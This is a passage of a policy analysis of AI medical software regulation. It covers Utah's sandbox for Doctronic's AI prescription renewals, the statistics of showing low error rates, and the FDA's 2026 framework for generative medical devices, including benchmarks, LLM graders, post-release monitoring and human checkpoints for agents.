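A company could make the same comparison before release by running thousands of conversations with different accents, background noise and changes of mind, and counting the wrong entries. This is easier than most tests of generative AI because there is only one correct record of what a patient said. The FDA already requires data that UpDoc imports from new sources to match manually entered values exactly. The agency has published no error rate for the conversation, which would be better evidence of this product's safety than the predicate is. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the agency's risk grid now places advice on adjusting basal insulin among the higher risks.

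UpDoc's defenders could fairly reply that the alternative is often no adjustment at all. Nayak and colleagues note that doctors typically change insulin doses at visits three to six months apart. A conversation may also catch errors a form would miss, by reading a number back or asking about an implausible one, though reading numbers back helps only if patients listen to the end. Speaking may be the only method that people who struggle with apps would keep up.

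DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026) announces an app that uses insulin data and continuous glucose readings from a sensor to recommend doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. Because the app relies on a sensor, clinicians neither approve each change nor have to enter the initial insulin settings. If the company's description is right, the FDA has accepted less clinical involvement in MODI than in UpDoc.

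UpDoc is moving towards conditions that are harder to measure. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a US government health research agency has chosen the company to build an autonomous agent for heart failure. No single reading guides heart failure treatment the way glucose guides insulin dosing. Clinicians use weight, blood pressure, blood tests and how breathless the patient feels. A patient who has gained two kilograms may be retaining fluid or may just have been eating more. An agent would have to ask the patient, and much of its safety would depend on understanding the answer.

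## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In Utah, software from Doctronic assesses whether patients should stay on a drug that a doctor once prescribed. Unlike UpDoc, which adjusts insulin within limits that the patient's own clinician has set, it works without the original prescriber. The programme became public in January 2026. Physicians who work with the company still approve each renewal, but the plan is to reduce their role in stages until they review only a sample of cases after the prescriptions have gone out.

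### What the state allowed

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox where it can suspend a state rule for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the 12-month agreement the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software renews a prescription. Federal law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue.

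The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The original list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not applied strictly, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the memo notes that kidney tests are relevant to it. The memo also proposes a compulsory blood test for patients who renew chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

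To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the old label or bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician. Otherwise the software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what else they take, and whether they have had side effects, allergies or recent illness. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

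Doctronic proposed the questions, the drug list and the review stages. Clinicians who advised the state had several riskier drugs removed before the launch, and state officials approved the result. The agreement describes no renewal cases that clinicians had labelled for training, so the physicians' reviews of real patients are the first test of the software on this task. Every month the company must report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with its decisions, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. The state can cancel the agreement at any time.

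The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the state's agreement only after the system was live, and on 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh assessment, and that patients who never get one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a good answer for the first stage but a weaker one for the later stages, when most renewals will go out before any physician has seen them.

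### Withdrawing the physicians in stages

In the first stage, a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so a human is in the loop. In the second, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards, so a human is on the loop. In the third, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month, and the software acts as an autonomous device for the rest.

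The signed agreement set the first stage at 250 patients in total and the second at the next 1,000. The state later made the first threshold stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

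In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that physicians still had to approve every recommendation. The original 12-month period ended that month, and the office says it has to decide on any continuation.

Utah has let other companies use AI to prescribe. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, and August AI does so for medicines that treat long-term conditions. Nolla Health's app can also issue a first prescription, for mild to moderate acne. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the conditions on Legion's service, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe those on Nolla's.

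| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start or renew eight acne creams and gels |
| Physicians review before release | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
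| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | A monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed case that called for a physician |

The state seems to have learned from its first attempt. Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

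### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that physicians review *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

A system that made a serious error in about 1.2% of renewals, or one in 84, would still have a 5% chance of completing the first stage's 250 renewals without a serious error. At that error rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors.

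To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewers need more cases:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

| Renewals reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 (both early stages of the original plan) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A single serious error would raise the last requirement to about 4,700 cases. The original plan therefore could not have ruled out a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 before moving to samples, even if nothing had gone wrong. The newer rule of 250 cases per group should produce more cases in total, but it can still only rule out rates above 1.2% within each group. That may be good enough for acne cream, but not for blood thinners, where an error can cause a fatal bleed.

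The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 2.4%.

It also assumes that later cases resemble the reviewed ones. The company's list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state's groups follow these classes, 250 uneventful renewals could consist mostly of aspirin and show little about the other two. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the state concedes in its memo that nobody knows how the people who choose this service differ from other patients. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug would help with the first problem but not the second.

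The software may change as well. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. His co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs later. A version that approves more requests is a different system, so the earlier 250 cases are poor evidence about it. An FDA change plan would have to state in advance how the company will test such a change. The Stanford scholar Michelle Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep" in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

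Reviewing a sample of renewals in the third stage is a poor way to find rare errors, as is re-reading a sample of unread mammograms. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, or ten a month. A 5% random sample would include one of these errors about every two months, and in about 60% of months it would include none. Physicians could review a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs and a smaller share of the rest, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

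### What agreement with physicians measures

Before the launch, Doctronic relied on a study, co-written by both its founders, of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%, so the plans matched in nearly all the cases where the diagnoses differed. This may be because many urgent-care problems have the same treatment, or because the standard for a match was loose. The study is weak evidence about renewals because an urgent-care visit concerns a new complaint, while a renewal depends on what has changed since a doctor chose the drug.

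Results from the first five months of the pilot are more relevant. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Of every 1,000 requests, then:

- The software recommended 720 renewals. The reviewing physician agreed with about 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
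- It passed on 280. Physicians thought it right to do so in about 193 cases and too cautious in 87.

A second physician then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. A rate of 97% would pass Nolla's test but 91% would not, and neither would pass Legion's. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

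The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office gave no details, but judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system cannot dispense controlled substances. This is reassuring about honest patients, but less so about people who learn which answers produce a renewal.

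The hardest problem with agreement rates is that the physician judges each case from information the software has gathered. According to the minutes of a Utah Medical Licensing Board meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that the AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it has, and that patients may leave things out. Suppose a patient on metformin has developed kidney disease and does not mention it. The software recommends a renewal, the physician reads the same answers and approves, and the case counts as agreement. The American College of Physicians also argues that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

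The patient's medical record might reveal the kidney disease, but Surescripts shows only prescriptions. The state considered requiring patients to either give access to their records or have a free video visit before renewal. In May, it decided to recommend that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to choose one of these, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. The state acknowledged in its memo that records matter most for long-term illness.

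An independent physician could test safety better by interviewing a random sample of patients, seeing their records and recent blood tests but not the software's recommendation. The state could also compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's users with those among similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. Both tests would cost much more than asking a physician to read the software's summary.

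### Access, cost and the usual alternative

Doctronic's supporters argue that the careful reassessment the medical board describes often does not happen. According to the state's memo, a covering clinician in a busy practice may approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Compared with these practices, software that asks about side effects and interactions every time could be an improvement. Oskowitz has called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no evidence supports that claim.

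The stronger argument concerns patients who would otherwise go without their medicines. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while a renewal by software can take minutes. The price at launch was $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The state's memo cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But that figure covers people who stop for any reason, including cost, side effects and forgetting. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

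The service may exclude some patients because they need to be online and to photograph an old label (Drug Topics, 2026). Many people also discover only at the pharmacy counter that they have run out of refills, and a service they must start themselves does not solve that problem. In its status report, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

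Physicians who object to AI renewals say that a renewal visit can reveal possible side effects. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. Patients also answer questions about symptoms when they use the software, but it cannot examine a rash.

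The case for the pilot is therefore strongest for a patient with a stable condition, a low-risk drug and no doctor, and weakest for someone on a blood thinner who could see a doctor. In May the state proposed safeguards for patients on blood thinners, who would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, receive only 30 days' supply at first and see a physician at about day 90. The state's later list of changes to the agreement includes the new threshold and the two removed drugs, but not these safeguards.

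### Consent and the claim to a human

Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this and consent to take part. They may ask for a human physician at any point, without giving a reason.

This is more than many patients get when a practice renews a prescription from a queue. But consent means less when the alternative is a two-month wait or no medicine. Patients also cannot easily tell when they need a human, because they do not know which questions the software should have asked. Their right to ask for a physician is therefore a poor substitute for rules that refer risky cases automatically. The right still helps patients who do not understand a question, or who would disclose a drinking problem only to a person.

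Doctronic charges $39 for an ordinary video visit. If patients who ask for a human had to pay that instead of $4, many would presumably stay with the software. The state could prevent this by requiring the company to charge the same for a renewal whether or not the patient asks for a physician to review it.

In May the state also found that Doctronic's terms of service undermined what patients were agreeing to. The terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability. The signed agreement had no insurance clause, but the state now requires companies to buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or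 insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such insurance.

Each renewal still carries a physician's name. The state presents this as proof that an accountable practitioner is responsible for every order, and says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several of its rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Once the review before release ends, the named physician may therefore never have seen the case, and the state has agreed not to discipline them for that.

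### State licences and federal device law

It is unclear whether the FDA or the states, which license doctors, should regulate software that prescribes. Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, which some experts think the company needs, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

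In the first stage of the pilot, Doctronic can argue that its software falls under the FDA's exemption for decision support, because a physician reviews each recommendation. In the second stage, no clinician reviews the renewal before the pharmacy gets it, so that argument largely no longer applies. Federal review would then become more relevant at the same time as the state relaxes its own review.

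The FDA has shown little interest so far. In January it declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its remit. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or act later. Utah does not claim to settle the question, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits.

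Defenders of the state's approach can reply that a sandbox lets officials learn from real use, publish the terms and stop the test quickly. But software in the sandbox can reach patients without passing the examinations required of doctors or satisfying the FDA, as devices must. Because of this gap, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a form of licensing for AI. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber only if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. That would keep both checks, but AI prescribing would start more slowly.

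Other states may act before Congress does. Doctronic has talked with officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects disputes like Utah's in other states with sandboxes, including Arizona, Delaware and Texas. States using the same software could pool their reviews and reach 3,000 cases much sooner than any one of them could alone. They would have to use the same definition of a serious error, and the company would have to run the same version in every state.

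## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative medical devices

Utah wrote its own terms for software that takes over part of a physician's job, and the FDA has now asked the public what terms should apply nationwide. On 18 August 2026, its device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions to answer by 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The agency says the paper does not set out what evidence makers will have to supply, and leaves open whether current law would allow the approach it discusses.

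The FDA has usually judged software by testing a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to sample this way when a device accepts open-ended questions and composes its answers. It is considering a process in which reviewers would first assess a function's risk, then have the maker test the device roughly as medicine tests its trainees, and then expect someone to keep checking it in use.

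### The risk grid

One axis of the FDA's grid is how independently the software acts. It has four levels:

- *Non-directive information*, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- *Action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- *Action under clinician supervision*, such as prescribing a drug while a clinician oversees the software.
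- *Fully autonomous action*, such as prescribing the drug with no clinician involved.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Four of the FDA examples that Innolitics describes show how the axes combine.

| Example | How independently the software acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Limited |
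| Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Gives information that directs an action | Severe |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

The last two examples are at the same level of activity, but the stroke treatment is much riskier because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed. In the strep example, a test has also already confirmed the diagnosis, so the software has less to get wrong.

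Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The less a person oversees the software, the likelier it is that an error reaches the patient. One can write the same idea as a product:

expected harm per use = error rate × share of errors that nobody stops × harm per error

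The grid covers the second and third terms and leaves the error rate to testing. Its treatment of the second term is optimistic if the FDA assumes that supervision works. A product supervised by a physician who approves almost everything is still on the third level, although the patient may be hardly safer than on the fourth. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA does recognise automation bias as a problem with fluent text. It would be more consistent to let a maker claim the lower level only after measuring how many errors the product's supervisors catch.

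Makers also can't tell yet what a position on the grid would mean for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each region requires, how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, or which functions count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that abrupt lines between regions would lead makers to design their products around those lines instead of around the risk. This worry is fair because the FDA's exemption for decision support already rewards software that looks easy to check.

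### Why "talk to your doctor" does not lower the level

The FDA doubts that a maker can keep a chatbot on the lowest level by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the agency sees directiveness as a continuum. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend".

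Suppose someone tells two chatbots that their chest hurts after moving furniture. One lists common causes of chest pain and the signs of a heart attack. The other replies that the pain sounds muscular, that a day's rest usually helps, and that they can talk to their doctor if it continues. The second answer tells them to stay at home. The mention of a doctor doesn't give them any way to judge whether that advice is right, and if it is wrong, they may contact the doctor too late.

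A conversation can also drift from general facts about blood pressure to a suggestion, ten messages later, to skip tonight's pill. The FDA is therefore considering judging these products over realistic conversations, which would require testers to conduct whole exchanges instead of scoring single replies.

The FDA is considering whether software for patients belongs higher on the axis of consequences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that it does. The Chamber argues that a tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment is far less risky than one that tells the patient to change a dose now, and that the FDA should look at the whole path from output to action, including any qualified reviewer along the way. The Chamber is right that the whole path matters, but for many home products the patient is the only reviewer, so a presumption that the maker can rebut with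 evidence seems reasonable.

The FDA may also place some informational functions higher, such as software that measures something, processes a signal or analyses a laboratory sample. A nurse can question a suggested diagnosis but usually has no other way to check a number. For software that decides who needs urgent care, the agency would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. If a test counted only missed emergencies, a chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would get a perfect score.

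### An examination in ten parts

The FDA's proposed "competency-based" approach resembles how doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing bodies examine a trainee's knowledge and reasoning, then observe supervised practice, without testing every case the doctor might meet. Similarly, the maker would first benchmark the device, which means testing it at large scale away from patients, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. The maker would have to test the finished product with its own prompts and safeguards, because a good score for the underlying foundation model does not show how the product behaves.

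Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a maker would choose those that fit its product's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
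| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, without settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no pressure on the patient |
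| Generalisability | Consistency | Stable answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Similar results across ages, accents, dialects and reading levels |
| Agents | Multi-step action | Safe plans, attention to tool errors, a human check before irreversible steps |

Software can run most of the tests. It can ask the device the same question a hundred times, reword it, and play a confused or manipulative patient in long conversations. People decide which elements apply, write the scoring rules or have experts validate them, and set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Lenz points out that pass marks should come from a written specification of what the device must do, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a product whose answers vary.

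The FDA also identifies three weaknesses of public benchmarks. The model may have seen the questions in training, the best models may all score near the top, and the questions may not resemble real patients. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency raises the option of having independent organisations maintain the test sets and run part of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common examination because reviewers could compare scores across products. Makers would soon prepare for it, though, so clinicians would have to keep writing new questions.

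The Chamber rejects the word "competency" because it implies that a system has general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test defined tasks under the intended conditions instead. Its list of tasks, which includes gathering information and recognising when to escalate, is close to the FDA's own elements, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The rest matters because a good score on a 200-question exam is stronger evidence of a doctor's ability than of a language model's. A person who can answer the hard questions can nearly always answer the easy ones, but a language model has less predictable gaps and may fail on cases the exam left out.

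### Language models as graders

Grading thousands of free-text answers takes a lot of clinicians' time, which is expensive. The FDA wants adjudicators to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. It adds that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which sells testing services of this kind, reads this as conditional permission to use a language model as grader. It suggests that experts might annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a model to judge the rest.

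A grader makes its own mistakes, and these distort the result. Let *p* be the true share of the device's answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as wrong. Then

reported error rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 2% of the answers are wrong and the grader catches 90% of those but also fails 5% of the correct ones, the reported rate is

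0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

which is more than three times the true figure. A lenient grader errs the other way. If it catches half of the wrong answers and never fails a correct one, it reports 1%. Clinicians can correct for this by grading a sample themselves to measure *s* and *f*:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%

A sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones. If the grader caught 18 of those 20, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To narrow that range, the experts would need to collect many more wrong answers than a random sample provides.

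Simple agreement is a poor test of a grader. In this example, a program that passed every answer would agree with the clinicians 98% of the time but miss every answer they failed. In Innolitics' own 2024 method, engineers and radiologists audited the grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, which would not be enough by itself. Using a grader that is independent of the maker does not guarantee independent judgement either, because different language models can make the same mistakes.

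Using a language model as a grader can reduce the number of answers that experts read, perhaps greatly. Experts still have to define what counts as a wrong answer, grade the sample used to calibrate the model, and settle cases where graders disagree.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA doubts that benchmarks can fully predict performance in real care, so the second stage adds evidence from clinical conditions. The proposal lists five forms of this evidence, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column of the table lists tasks that software could plausibly take on.

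| Form | What people do | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Choose past cases and define the right answers | Run the device on thousands of records, and supply synthetic cases where real ones are scarce |
| Shadow deployment | Treat patients as usual without seeing the outputs, then compare | Record the outputs and pick out disagreements |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients, and experts assess the exchange | Transcribe and pre-score the conversations |
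| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | Sort the cases and hide which answers came from the device |
| Prospective study | Patients take part, and researchers follow what happens to them | Collect data and send reminders |

Shadow deployment suits a program that drafts radiology reports, because a radiologist can work normally without seeing the drafts. It can't test a chatbot's effect on patients, because they can't hold a conversation with a chatbot whose answers are hidden. Actors playing patients can test some of that effect, but unlike many real patients, they know which symptoms matter.

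A maker would choose a form based on the device's risk and justify the choice. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment alone would be enough. Without them, makers of similar products could choose very different amounts of human work.

When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could determine whether a product passes. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the reviewing physicians thought that fewer than a third of the clinical officers' decisions after a red signal were justified. A tool no better than the typical decision in that sample would pass a comparison with ordinary practice but fail one with the panel. Comparing a device with ordinary practice makes sense if patients would otherwise get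 exactly that care, but it risks building a low standard into software that thousands of clinics then use.

### More uncertainty before release, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmark and compare the results with thresholds set in advance, independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and software could monitor for drift.

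Innolitics strongly favours this trade. A study before release covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a small company before its first sale. Monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted, and a serious maker would monitor its product anyway.

The trade also moves some of the risk to patients. Suppose the FDA allows a chatbot a serious error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 1%. The chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, and clinicians review a random 500 of them. They would need to review about 1,600 conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is over the limit, which would take just over three months. By then the chatbot would have had about 160,000 conversations and made about 800 more serious errors than the limit allows. The clinicians could have reviewed 1,600 test answers before release with the same amount of work, and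 no patient would have acted on a wrong answer.

That argument applies only to errors that a test could have found. Drift, unusual patients and user behavior that no actor imagined show up only in use. Delaying a useful product also harms people who have no doctor to ask. The trade-off therefore seems defensible for functions where errors do limited harm and are soon noticed, provided the maker can withdraw the product within hours. It is much less defensible where errors stay hidden, as with false negatives in eye screening.

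The FDA uses the term "supervisory agents" for software that could do some of the monitoring. Such an agent could read all 50,000 conversations. If it caught 90% of the 500 bad ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, clinicians would get about 2,900 flagged conversations a month, of which 450 would be bad. That is about one in every six or seven, compared with one in 100 in a random sample. This is a good use of automation, but the agent would still miss 50 bad conversations a month, and reviewers would need to read a small random sample as well to learn what kinds of errors it misses. Hall Render notes that the FDA expects supervisory tools to need evaluation too, which again requires experts to judge which conversations were bad.

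The FDA has left open who does the monitoring, and mentions manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the agency to rely heavily on updates from the companies. If it does, the clinicians who review samples should at least not work for the manufacturer, as the FDA's wording already suggests.

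The FDA's past practice gives some reason to doubt that it will make the trade. Lenz says that existing guidance on high-risk and novel devices already lets data gathered after release fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. A pilot called TEMPO goes further by exempting companies from authorisation before release while they collect real-world data, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

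### When the supplier changes the model

When a company builds a device on someone else's foundation model, the device can change suddenly because the supplier releases a new version, alters what the model refuses to answer, or retires the version the company tested. The FDA's existing rules mostly assume that the maker decides when a device changes. Lenz explains that under the quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative device may drift without any design change.

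The FDA is considering a range of responses to any modification, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. The maker could rerun the original benchmark and compare the scores. A change control plan might cover some updates in advance. A maker can hardly describe a future model that another company hasn't built yet, but it could commit to the tests that any new version must pass, which relies on people having written those tests well.

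The maker has to notice when a supplier changes its model. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a standard test every night, which software can do without help. Lawyers can negotiate terms such as advance notice of updates, the right to stay on a fixed version, and access to information for testing. If the supplier refuses these terms, the maker needs someone with the authority to switch the product off when the nightly score falls, and staff who can do the work by hand until it is back on.

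The FDA also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer would confidentially describe its architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments to give notice of updates. With permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared it to the files that let the agency examine a gel capsule when the manufacturer won't share the recipe with drug companies.

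The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its product safe. Developers have little reason to take part, which the FDA acknowledges by asking about their "limited incentive to disclose". A capsule manufacturer depends on drug companies for its sales, but a large AI developer may earn very little from medical devices. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete on disclosure. Requiring makers of high-risk devices to build only on models with a file would be a more reliable incentive, though it would narrow their choice of models.

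### Human checkpoints for agents

AI agents can plan a task, use other software and act over several steps. Hall Render notes that agents for care coordination, paperwork or patient outreach may fall outside the FDA's authority, while an agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may fall within it. The FDA asks whether autonomy, the use of tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for extra tests. In the benchmark, testers would check whether an agent pauses for human input before it takes an irreversible action.

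A stroke agent might read the scan report, check whether the patient takes blood thinners, calculate a dose and order the clot-dissolving drug. If each of the four steps is right 99% of the time, all four are right in 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of cases, so the agent makes a mistake for about one patient in 25. The order is the irreversible step, so a checkpoint belongs just before it.

What the clinician sees at that point matters as much as the pause. If the screen shows only that the patient is eligible and the dose is 63 mg, the clinician can't tell that the agent overlooked a blood thinner. The agent should show the scan report, the medication list and the patient's weight, and the clinician needs a minute to read them. Delay harms stroke patients, so the checkpoint has to catch enough errors to justify that minute.

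Someone also has to decide which steps are irreversible. Giving a drug is an obvious case, but a message that persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine can be just as hard to undo. If the maker marks too many steps as irreversible, clinicians will approve them out of habit. It would be reasonable for the clinicians who do the work to choose the checkpoints with the maker, and for testers to plant errors before each one and count how many the reviewers catch.

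### What the commenters wanted

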